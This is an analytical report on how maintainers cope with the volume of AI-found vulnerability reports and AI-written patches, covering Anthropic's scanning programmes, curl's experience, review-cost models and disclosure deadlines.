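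All of this work is triage, which comes before anyone writes or reviews a patch. A finding that waited four years for triage would still need a fix, and someone would still have to review it.

Confirmed bugs can then wait again to be reported. By November the firms had confirmed 6,009 findings, but maintainers had received only 1,862 reports that had gone through this process. Part of the difference is duplicates, which Anthropic counts as confirmed. Anthropic also says many confirmed bugs remain unreported because it and the firms lack the capacity to report them.

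Anthropic had sent another 3,225 reports directly to maintainers, so 63% of the 5,087 reports that had reached 680 projects had received no outside review.

Since October, Anthropic has offered the direct route as a service called OSS Scanner, which sends enrolled projects reports as soon as the model produces them and leaves the triage to their maintainers. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) describes the shortage of people to validate findings as the bottleneck. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) recommends the service only for projects that can already keep up with verified reports of serious vulnerabilities.

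In an early test of the scanner, penetration testers, who attack systems with the owner's permission, assessed 97 high- and critical-severity findings from 48 projects. Of these, 85 met Anthropic's criteria for disclosure, 11 were genuine but duplicated other findings or known issues, and one was invalid (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers*). Pogorelec quotes Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation as saying that Anthropic's reports were as good as those from people and sometimes better. Arapov also said that an attached exploit lets an engineer verify the bug right away.

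Duplicates seem to have been a bigger problem outside that test. EconoTimes reports that by 8 October, maintainers who had asked for reports in bulk had received nearly 5,000 unverified ones. Anthropic's count of direct reports on 2 November was only 3,225, because it had stopped counting the many it found to be duplicates of its other findings. If both figures cover the same reports, about a third of them were redundant or later withdrawn.

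### Whether maintainers have fixed 217 bugs or 629

VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, has been the programme's most persistent critic. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) compares the 37,966 findings with the 217 that Anthropic's disclosure ledger marks as fixed. VulnCheck calls it "a staggering failure" that, by this measure, maintainers have fixed 0.6% of the findings, with only 15 more fixed since the August update.

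Anthropic's dashboard, however, lists 629 bugs as patched. Anthropic has not explained the gap, but the two figures seem to count different things. The 629 covers every reported bug that a maintainer has since fixed, whether or not the maintainer replied to the report, while the 217 counts ledger entries labeled "fixed".

The ledger is a list of digital fingerprints that let Anthropic later prove what it found without revealing it now. Anthropic adds the name of the affected project only once a bug's disclosure window has closed. Garrity, who writes for VulnCheck, could count the projects behind all 202 entries marked as fixed in August, so Anthropic had presumably published those details. Most likely, then, the 217 are fixes whose details are public and the other 412 are fixes whose details Anthropic is still withholding. Cornelißen also treats the 217 as part of the 629.

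VulnCheck's own research suggests that 217 is too low. VulnCheck has traced 442 entries in CVE, the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, to Anthropic's work. A CVE entry does not prove that a fix exists, but projects usually publish the two together.

The choice of denominator matters even more. Maintainers can't fix bugs that nobody has told them about, and they had received 5,087 reports, not 37,966. They had patched 12% of the bugs reported to them, up from 6% in May.

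Anthropic gave three reasons in May for the low number of patches. Most reports were still inside the usual 90-day disclosure window. Some projects fix bugs without announcing the fixes, so Anthropic has to search for those patches with Claude and probably misses some. Maintainers were also overloaded.

The first reason has weakened with time. By 2 November, the 1,596 reports that Anthropic had sent by 22 May were more than five months old. Even if all 629 patches were for those reports, about 60% of the reports would have no recorded fix. Some may not need one, since Anthropic had sent 1,129 of the reports without outside review, and some of those could be duplicates or mistakes.

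VulnCheck is also right to question the programme's advertised accuracy. Anthropic's 94.2% rate of valid findings covers only the 17% of candidates that the firms have reviewed, and it counts duplicates and real bugs that a maintainer might decline to fix. The rate shows that Claude seldom invents bugs, but it doesn't measure how many are worth a maintainer's time. Among findings that both Claude and a maintainer had rated for severity, Garrity found that Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. A maintainer who sorted the queue by Claude's ratings would treat nearly everything as urgent.

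Recorded fixes have arrived at a fairly steady rate of three a day since May, while the number of reports has tripled. At three fixes a day, maintainers would need about four years to patch the 4,458 reported bugs that have no recorded fix. So even if the outside firms confirmed bugs much faster, many of those bugs would still have to wait for maintainers to patch them.

### What the reports cost curl

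Stenberg (2025) writes in *From suspicion to published curl CVE* that curl was getting three or four security reports a week in September 2025. Seven experienced maintainers assessed them. Many of the reports were worthless, and some described functions that did not exist or crashes that had never happened. On 1 February 2026, curl stopped paying people who found vulnerabilities, in order to discourage bad reports.

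The bad reports then largely disappeared, though probably not only because the payments had ended. In *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026), curl's lead developer writes that reports became more frequent and much better in March. About 15% to 16% turned out to be vulnerabilities, at least as high a share as before AI-written reports became common. By October, he described false reports as practically gone in *ignore the slop* (Stenberg, 2026). The hundreds of reports in the preceding months had all involved AI to some extent.

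Better reports mean more work, because a maintainer can dismiss an invented crash quickly but has to investigate a real one. Reports were also becoming more frequent. Willison (2026), in *The pressure*, quotes Stenberg as saying in May that curl was receiving more than one a day, four to five times the 2024 rate. Curl took no vulnerability reports in July so that its maintainers could rest, as Stenberg announced in *curl summer of bliss* (2026). For a time in October, the team received about ten new reports a day, and Stenberg's weekly letter of 24 October 2026 describes spending most of that week on them.

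In 2025, Stenberg estimated that each report took three or four people between 30 minutes and three hours apiece, or 1.5 to 12 hours of work in total. If a typical report takes 3.5 hours, ten a day would require 35 hours of daily work, which is more than four full-time people could do. Most of curl's security team do not work on curl full time.

OSS Scanner added to this load. A curl maintainer had enrolled the project in late October, and on 5 November the team received an automated email announcing 45 vulnerabilities. According to VulnCheck, by 9 November curl had published 34 reports and rejected 19 of them as not being vulnerabilities, with nine still awaiting assessment.

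By 18 November the team had reached a verdict on all 45, which Stenberg reported in *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026):

| Curl's verdict | Reports |
|---|---:|
| Vulnerability, all of low severity | 5 |
| Real bug, but not a vulnerability | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

Curl decided that 40 of the 45 findings were not vulnerabilities, though 41 described a real problem. The penetration testers' results were much better, but they assessed only findings that the scanner considered serious, whereas it had rated 44 of curl's 45 as low severity. Curl had also recently raised its standard for what counts as a vulnerability. Stenberg describes the problems in this batch as more theoretical than those users report.

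The batch also gives a rare look at the patches that come with such reports. Some were almost exactly what curl needed, but more often a maintainer had to work through a very long report and write the fix. The completely wrong report advised replacing curl's correct code with an inferior version, which would have created the vulnerability that the report warned about.

After 13 days, curl's maintainers had dealt with 30 of the 41 real problems. That is fast for a small team, and it fits Stenberg's claim that fixes are usually quick once the team understands the bug. But these maintainers know curl very well, and most of the bugs were minor.

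Curl also faces a steep rise in pull requests made with AI, according to Stenberg's October letter. He suspects that some contributors do not understand the changes their agents produced. Curl responded by allowing each contributor only two open pull requests at a time, which limits the queue without lowering the standard for patches.

Since 26 October, curl has asked people to report low- and medium-severity vulnerabilities in public. Stenberg explained in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026) that whenever curl announces fixes, many researchers immediately use AI to search them for omissions. If the discussion is public from the start, those researchers can find an incomplete fix before curl releases it. Stenberg doesn't expect each report to take less work, but he expects more people to share it.

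### The cost of one correct fix

These records make it possible to estimate what a correct fix costs. Suppose a model writes patches for a confirmed vulnerability and a reviewer checks them until one is correct. If the reviewer makes no mistakes, the average cost is

cost per correct fix = (generation cost + reviewer hours × hourly cost) ÷ share of patches that are correct

Generating a patch costs about $2 to $3, so the calculation below uses $2.50. It takes the share of correct patches to be 26%, the clean rate in 1Password's study of complex vulnerabilities. The two hours of review per patch and the reviewer's rate of $100 an hour, or roughly $200,000 a year, are assumptions. With these figures, each correct fix costs $779, of which only about $10 is for generation.

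The other rows change one input at a time:

| Case | Cost per correct fix |
|---|---:|
| Starting case | $779 |
| Free generation | $769 |
| Generation at $25 per patch | $865 |
| Half an hour of review | $202 |
| Four hours of review | $1,548 |
| Reviewer paid $50 an hour | $394 |
| Reviewer paid $200 an hour | $1,548 |
| 59% of patches correct | $343 |
| 80% of patches correct | $253 |

Cheaper models would hardly change the cost of each correct fix, but more accurate ones could cut it by more than half. Even spending ten times as much on generation would make sense if it raised the share of correct patches from 26% to 59%, because each correct fix would then cost $381.

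Automated checks help for the same reason. Suppose $5 of extra computing per patch removes half of the wrong patches and none of the correct ones. The reviewer then sees 63 of every 100 patches, and the cost falls from $779 to about $513. The saving would be smaller if the remaining wrong patches took longer to judge.

As before, counting a full review for every patch probably overstates the cost. The formula also leaves out triage, which can cost more than reviewing the patch. At 3.5 hours per report and $100 an hour, curl would spend $350 on each OSS Scanner report. One in nine reports was a vulnerability, so triage would cost $3,150 per confirmed vulnerability, about four times the $779. This supports Stenberg's view that confirmation takes most of the effort at curl. But if the 36 other bugs were also worth fixing, triage would cost only about $384 per real problem.

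The largest cost may come from the wrong patches that reviewers miss. The hypothetical reviewers described earlier catch 70% of wrong patches and reject 10% of correct ones. If only 26% of patches are correct, they will merge about 95 wrong patches for every 100 correct ones. The labour and computing cost per correct fix rises to $865 because the reviewers reject some correct patches. If each wrong merge later causes $1,000 of harm, the total cost per correct fix is about $1,814.

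Extra review is worth paying for when it costs less than the harm it prevents. Suppose that spending four hours per patch instead of two raises the catch rate from 70% to 90%. The extra time costs $200 per patch and prevents about 15 wrong merges for every 100 patches, so it is worthwhile if the average wrong merge would do more than about $1,350 of harm. A flaw in an abandoned hobby project may do no harm, but curl runs in billions of installations, and one serious flaw there could easily do far more than that.

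The catch rates here are invented, and nobody has measured how much an extra two hours improves review. A project could measure both by logging its reviewers' hours and planting a few known-bad patches.

### Organisations that absorbed the volume

Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing the AI model Mythos Preview, according to Anthropic. That was more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an earlier model. Mozilla's long-standing rules require a second engineer to review each change to Firefox, so a human presumably reviewed every fix. At two hours each, the reviews would take 542 hours, which four full-time engineers could complete in under a month.

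That is easily manageable for an organisation with a large paid staff. The total of 271 shows only that Mozilla could handle the volume. To judge how thorough its review was, we would need to know how many patches the reviewers sent back and how many merged patches later proved incomplete.

There is even less evidence about the more than 2,100 fixes that companies made in three weeks with Claude Security, Anthropic's tool for scanning a customer's own code. Anthropic's *Claude Security* says that users can inspect each proposed change and that nothing ships without their approval. A person therefore decided on every patch, but at Vercel, people used to approve over half of all changes without leaving a comment. Anthropic has not published how many proposed patches customers rejected, or how many of the 2,100 fixes closed the vulnerability completely.

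Each report took much more human effort in the pilot by GitHub and Microsoft, which reduced thousands of raw findings to 99 reports. The manual checking took about two days for each of the six projects. That works out to about one hour per report if one person did the checking, or nearly seven if all seven Microsoft researchers worked the full two days. At $100 an hour, the checking cost between about $100 and $700 per report.

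The money seems to have been well spent. By mid-November, maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 vulnerabilities (56%), compared with 12% of the bugs that Anthropic had reported. The pilot was small, and its six projects may have been unusually well staffed or had unusually keen maintainers. Still, its fixes probably had the most thorough review of the three cases, because a security researcher worked out each repair before a maintainer who knew the code decided whether to merge it.

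All three cases involve paid staff, and in the first two the organisations were repairing their own software, so they could decide which bugs mattered and did not have to persuade a stranger to act. Their success shows that review can handle hundreds or thousands of fixes when someone pays for it, but it is much weaker evidence that volunteers could do the same.

A study of ordinary software development offers a different reason for optimism. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., July 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered its staff to double their output with AI. The number of pull requests per developer doubled, and the share that the company later reverted did not rise. If reviewers had let many more faulty changes through, we might expect more reverts.

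As at Vercel, though, reverts mostly reflect mistakes that somebody noticed. Even then, the team may fix a security flaw with a new patch instead of reverting the old change, because other code now depends on it.

Security mistakes are also so rare that even a large increase would barely change the overall revert rate. For example, a company might revert 1% of its pull requests and introduce a serious vulnerability in one of every 1,000. If the rate of such vulnerabilities tripled, and the company noticed and reverted one in ten of the additional ones during the study, its revert rate would rise from 1% to only 1.02%. A study of this size would be unlikely to detect that change. And because output doubled, a steady revert rate means that the number of reverted changes doubled too.

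He and colleagues therefore provide good evidence that output can double without a large increase in obvious failures. To find out whether reviewers missed more vulnerabilities, security experts would have to examine a random sample of changes merged before and after the increase.

### Who pays for review

The person or company that finds a bug pays for the scan, the maintainer spends time on triage and review, and users bear most of the harm from a wrong fix. None of them sees the whole burden. At nine cents a finding, a finder has little reason to stop before the hundredth minor bug. A volunteer who rushes a review saves an evening and will probably never meet the people it harms.

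Some companies that use AI to find bugs pay for part of the human work. Anthropic hires the six outside firms that triage its findings. Its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure* commits it to aim for human-reviewed reports, to suggest fixes where it can and to send reports at a pace that suits maintainers. OSS Scanner skips the human review for projects that agree to this, so their maintainers do the triage that Anthropic would otherwise pay for.

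Much of the other support has been credits for using AI models. TechInformed's *Anthropic launches Project Glasswing to prevent AI driven cyberattacks* reports that Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits for its models and $4 million in donations to open-source organisations. In *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, Anthropic announced a further $35 million in credits for open-source security.

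Credits pay for generation, which makes up about 1% of the cost of a correct fix in the starting case above. Maintainers could also reduce the hours of human work by spending credits on removing duplicates, writing tests or searching for ways around a patch. But credits can't pay a volunteer to take a day off from another job. The $4 million in cash would pay for 40,000 hours at $100 an hour, or about 20 full-time reviewers for a year.

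Paying maintainers for triage would be fairly cheap by comparison. At curl's 3.5 hours per report, assessing all 3,225 reports that Anthropic sent without outside review would cost about $1.1 million. If finders had to pay for triage, they would also have good reason to remove duplicates first and hold back bugs that nobody is likely to trigger.

However, such a payment would have to apply to more than the largest companies. Stenberg points out that if curl had not enrolled in OSS Scanner, other people with similar tools would probably have found the same bugs and reported them separately. Anthropic is one large company, so curl could ask it for money or leave its service, and Stenberg is considering leaving if the findings remain this trivial. Charging hundreds of individual researchers would be much harder, and some who couldn't or wouldn't pay would have found real vulnerabilities.

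## Whether waiting for review does more harm than merging a wrong fix

While a fix waits for review, people keep running the vulnerable program. Merging every fix immediately would shorten their exposure, but it would also let through some wrong fixes that a reviewer might have caught.

### Comparing the two kinds of harm

Let q be the chance that attackers exploit a flaw while its fix waits for review, and D the damage they would do. As before, w is the share of patches that are wrong and c is the reviewers' catch rate, so skipping review raises the chance of merging a wrong fix by w × c. If a wrong fix does damage W on average, waiting is better when

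q × D < w × c × W

W is hard to estimate because wrong fixes do different kinds of harm. A wrong fix might leave the flaw open while users drop other precautions because they believe they are safe. It might also add a new flaw or take a service offline.

The table compares two invented cases, using only assumed figures. In both, the fix waits five days, 20% of patches are wrong and reviewers catch 70% of the wrong ones.

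| | Publicly known flaw in a web framework | Privately reported minor flaw in a payment library |
|---|---:|---:|
| Chance of exploitation during the wait | 30% | 0.1% |
| Damage from exploitation | $2 million | $200,000 |
| Expected harm from waiting | $600,000 | $200 |
| Extra chance of a wrong fix without review | 14% | 14% |
| Damage from a wrong fix | $1 million | $50,000 |
| Expected harm from skipping review | $140,000 | $7,000 |

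If the web framework's maintainers must either wait five days for review or merge without it, they should merge without it. The payment library's maintainers should wait, because attackers are unlikely to strike that week and a wrong fix might stop customers from paying.

However, the patch may spend most of the five days in the queue. Suppose the review itself takes half a day and the maintainers do it first. If attackers are equally likely to strike at any time, the chance of exploitation in the web framework falls to about 3.5%, and the expected harm from waiting falls to $70,000. That is half the expected harm from skipping review, so the maintainers should move the urgent patch to the front of the queue and still review it.

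Much of the delay in real cases is unrelated to patch review. Willison (2026) reproduces a timeline from the security company Wiz, whose researchers used AI to find a flaw in the programming language PHP that let outsiders run code on some websites. Wiz reported the flaw on 24 August 2026. PHP's security team acknowledged the report on 21 September and released a fix on 21 October. Of those 58 days, 28 passed before the team began developing a fix, so faster patch review could not have shortened that part of the delay.

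### Shorter disclosure deadlines

People who report vulnerabilities try to limit such delays by setting a date for publication. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (November 2026) cuts the company's deadline from 90 days to 30 for high- and critical-severity flaws and to 45 for all others. The change applies to flaws reported from 1 January 2027. Anthropic argues that the old deadline assumed people would write fixes at human speed and that nobody else was likely to find the same bug. Models now help write fixes, and when one model finds a bug, another is increasingly likely to find it too.

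Anthropic may extend a deadline by 14 days if the maintainer is making progress, and it will negotiate a timeline for software that is hard to update, such as critical infrastructure. If attackers are already exploiting a flaw, the target remains seven days.

The new deadlines do not cover AI findings that no person has reviewed, including those from OSS Scanner. *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (Zorz, 2026) notes that Anthropic has not said what deadline applies to them. The exclusion could affect many findings, since most of the reports Anthropic had sent by November had no outside review. For bugs that do have a 30-day deadline, a person will have confirmed that the bug is real, but the maintainer may still be the first to check whether a suggested patch is right.

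Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, is moving more gradually. In *Policy and Disclosure*, Silvanovich (2026) announces a 60-day deadline from February 2027 and a 30-day one from January 2028. Software companies had told the team that an abrupt change would expose unfixed flaws to attackers. They also worried that they would have to fix bugs Project Zero reported before more serious ones others reported, and that companies unable to meet the deadline might stop trying.

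Volunteers have had mixed reactions. The person who tracks security reports for GNOME, a desktop environment for Linux, cut its disclosure deadline from 90 days to 30 because its maintainers usually fix a bug within three weeks or not at all. But GNOME (2026) rejects the Linux kernel's practice of immediately publishing reports that seem to come from AI, calling it "unkind to maintainers" who might feel pressed to fix the bug urgently.

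A deadline that is reasonable for one report may be impossible to meet for 40. Willison (2026) quotes the maintainer of rclone, a file-copying program, who received about 20 security reports in the project's first ten years and then more than 40 in a single month. About three-quarters contained something worth investigating. At curl's 3.5 hours per report, 40 reports would take 140 hours, or three and a half weeks of full-time work, before anyone reviewed a fix. Anthropic can limit the pace of its own reports, but it can't control how many reports other people send.

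Deadlines can also affect the quality of fixes. On day 29, a maintainer with a doubtful patch has a strong reason to release it, because under Anthropic's policy a release normally delays publication of the full technical details by another 30 days. Project Zero also used to allow 30 extra days after a fix, but it will now publish on the same date whether or not a patch exists. This removes one incentive to release a superficial patch, although it may expose users who have not had time to install a good one.

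### How likely attackers are to strike first

The case for haste depends on attackers finding the same flaws soon. VulnCheck reports that the number of duplicates in Anthropic's ledger rose from two in September to more than 1,650 in November, and takes this as a sign that other people find and fix bugs while Anthropic's reports wait. But Anthropic updates the ledger in occasional large batches, and many of its reports duplicated its own other findings, so the jump is weak evidence of how often outsiders rediscover a bug. Torvalds' complaint that many people send the kernel's security list the same bugs is better evidence, though it does not give a rate either.

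AI can also help attackers exploit a flaw from very little information. Willison relays an account from Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer scientist who helps maintain the programming language OCaml. Within about ten minutes of developers sharing a security patch for discussion, a website was receiving requests that tried to reach files outside its public folders. Bots send such requests all the time, so this could have been a coincidence. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes stronger evidence from Madhavapeddy, whose own agents found the exploit from a rough description of the flaw before the public patch was available.

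Reviewing a patch in public may therefore show attackers where to look. Silvanovich suggests planning as if attackers can exploit a flaw as soon as a patch appears, and calls this a reasonable but imperfect model. Reviewing the patch in private avoids the problem only if the flaw is still secret. Jonathan Corbet, a Linux kernel developer and journalist, doubts that flaws found by AI are secret and thinks confidentiality may slow fixes. Someone replied that once the easy bugs are gone, access to a powerful model will not be enough to find the rest. If so, secrecy would still be useful for the flaws that are hardest to find, whose fixes probably also need the longest review.

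Attackers are known to have exploited few of the vulnerabilities found with AI. VulnCheck found that they had exploited two of the 442 catalogued vulnerabilities it traced to Anthropic, or 0.45%. In a broader set from the first half of 2026, they had exploited 14 of 1,061 vulnerabilities that people found with AI, or 1.3%, according to The Next Web. That is roughly the rate for all vulnerabilities published in the period. VulnCheck's Garrity concludes that AI has so far helped defenders more than attackers.

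These rates suggest a short wait is usually fairly safe. Suppose a typical flaw has a 0.45% chance of exploitation, spread evenly over 100 days. The chance during a five-day review would be about 0.02%. Using the 14% from the table, skipping review would be better only if an attack did over 600 times as much damage as a wrong fix.

But the count of two doesn't show how dangerous longer delays would be. Projects usually publish a catalogue entry together with a fix, so most of the 442 vulnerabilities were probably already fixed. Attackers might succeed much more often against flaws left unfixed for months. Some of the entries are also recent, and investigators may not have noticed every attack. With only two cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.05% to 1.6%, if the 442 were a random sample.

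A low exploitation rate can still mean many attacks when there are many flaws. Among the 4,458 bugs that Anthropic had reported and maintainers had not visibly fixed, a 0.45% rate would mean about 20 exploited flaws. The number of known flaws is also growing. Epoch AI counted more than 3.5 times as many high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities from 21 major organisations in June 2026 as in the highest month before Mythos Preview. So far, the number of exploited vulnerabilities has grown more slowly than the number published, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows*. However, attackers seem to be exploiting them sooner.

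### What happened when security fixes were wrong

People wrote and approved faulty security fixes long before AI wrote any. In December 2021, attackers began exploiting a flaw in Log4j, a Java library that records what a program does. They could send a server text that, once Log4j recorded it, made the server download and run their code. The volunteers behind Log4j released a fix, but within days researchers found that it left some less common configurations open to attack. The volunteers released a second fix, then a third for a related flaw that could crash a program.

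Apache, the foundation that hosts Log4j, requires at least three approving votes for a release, so the first fix did not depend on one person's judgement. Releasing it quickly was still the right decision, because it protected most users from attacks that were already happening, and another week of review would have left all of them exposed. The harm from a wrong fix depends on how much of the original flaw it leaves open.

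An incomplete fix did much more harm in 2025. On 8 July, Microsoft released fixes for two vulnerabilities in SharePoint, its document-sharing software. Attackers found ways around them and broke into hundreds of organisations. From 20 July, Microsoft issued emergency updates with stronger protection. Customers who had installed the first updates promptly had good reason to think they were safe.

Attackers often return to flaws that developers have already tried to fix. Maddie Stone of Project Zero reported that at least nine of the 18 previously unknown flaws that attackers were caught using in the first half of 2022 were variants of already-patched flaws. For all of 2022, the figure was 17 of 41. These numbers do not show how often fixes fail, because they leave out the fixes that worked. Some of the variants were also similar mistakes elsewhere in a program, so the original patch may have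 worked as intended.

Haste can also cause outages. In December 2025, the internet company Cloudflare changed its systems to protect customers from a serious flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. One change triggered a hidden bug, and many sites returned errors for about 25 minutes. The affected customers accounted for 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic. The following week, React's developers had to replace their first fix for a related flaw because it was incomplete. In 2026, Linux maintainers made the off-by-one error in their fix for Copy Fail.

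Human reviewers evidently miss some flaws, so a comparison with unreviewed AI patches should not assume that reviewed fixes are safe. But these cases suggest that W is rising, because attackers can use AI to search announced fixes for omissions, as researchers already do with curl's. A superficial patch whose gaps might once have gone unnoticed for years could now lead attackers to the remaining flaw within hours.

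### Policies between full review and none

A project could reserve full review for its most critical components and let automated checks decide on the rest. Vercel already does something similar for ordinary changes. But it is hard to know in advance where a mistake would matter. Log4j only writes log entries, and few companies would have put it on a list of critical software before December 2021. A bug's severity is also an incomplete guide to urgency because, as Silvanovich notes, it affects how much harm an attack does but not how likely attackers are to find the bug.

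Staged release limits the damage from mistakes that show up quickly. The developer sends a fix to a small share of users, watches for problems and withdraws it if something breaks. The change that caused Cloudflare's outage reached its whole network within seconds, and a gradual release would probably have affected far fewer sites.

This approach is much less useful against an incomplete security fix, which may cause no visible problem until someone attacks. Withdrawing a fix also reopens the original flaw. While the developer waits for results from the first 1% of users, attackers can study the patch and attack the other 99%.

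A temporary mitigation can give maintainers time to review the permanent fix properly. For the display-name flaw, whoever runs the service could reject any sign-up or name-change request with a name longer than 15 bytes before it reaches the program. In the web framework example, a mitigation that stopped 90% of attacks would reduce the expected harm of a five-day wait from $600,000 to $60,000. Waiting would then be better than skipping review, as long as the mitigation itself did less than $80,000 of harm.

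A mitigation depends on someone understanding the flaw well enough to block every route to it, and on users being able to do without whatever the mitigation turns off. One setting that Log4j's developers first recommended turned out not to protect every configuration. *How to fix a bug in a fix* (Silvanovich, 2026) describes systems that let large companies respond much faster than their normal updates allow. These systems handle only small numbers of vulnerabilities, so a company could use them for its most urgent flaws but not for hundreds of reports.

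Reviewing only a random sample of merged fixes takes the least review time. Suppose a project merges 1,000 fixes on automated checks alone, 200 of them wrong, and later has experts review 100 at random. The sample would contain about 20 wrong fixes, and experts with a 70% catch rate would find about 14, leaving about 186 in the program. Sampling is therefore mainly useful for measuring the error rate, so that a project can bring back full review where the rate is too high. It is reasonable only where the project can repair a mistake before it does serious harm, which is risky to assume if attackers examine every merged fix.

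Users who cannot wait could also install a fix before the project accepts it. In a mailing-list message quoted by Bachmeyer (2026), Demi Marie Obenour warns that security fixes may overwhelm a project's reviewers even if the reviewers are paid. Companies might then have to maintain their own patched copies until the project catches up. Bachmeyer considers this legitimate and notes that Linux distributions already do it to some extent.

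Patched copies let each company decide how much risk to accept, but they also duplicate review. If ten companies patch the same flaw separately, ten teams have to check a fix, and the maintainers still have to review whichever version the companies send back.
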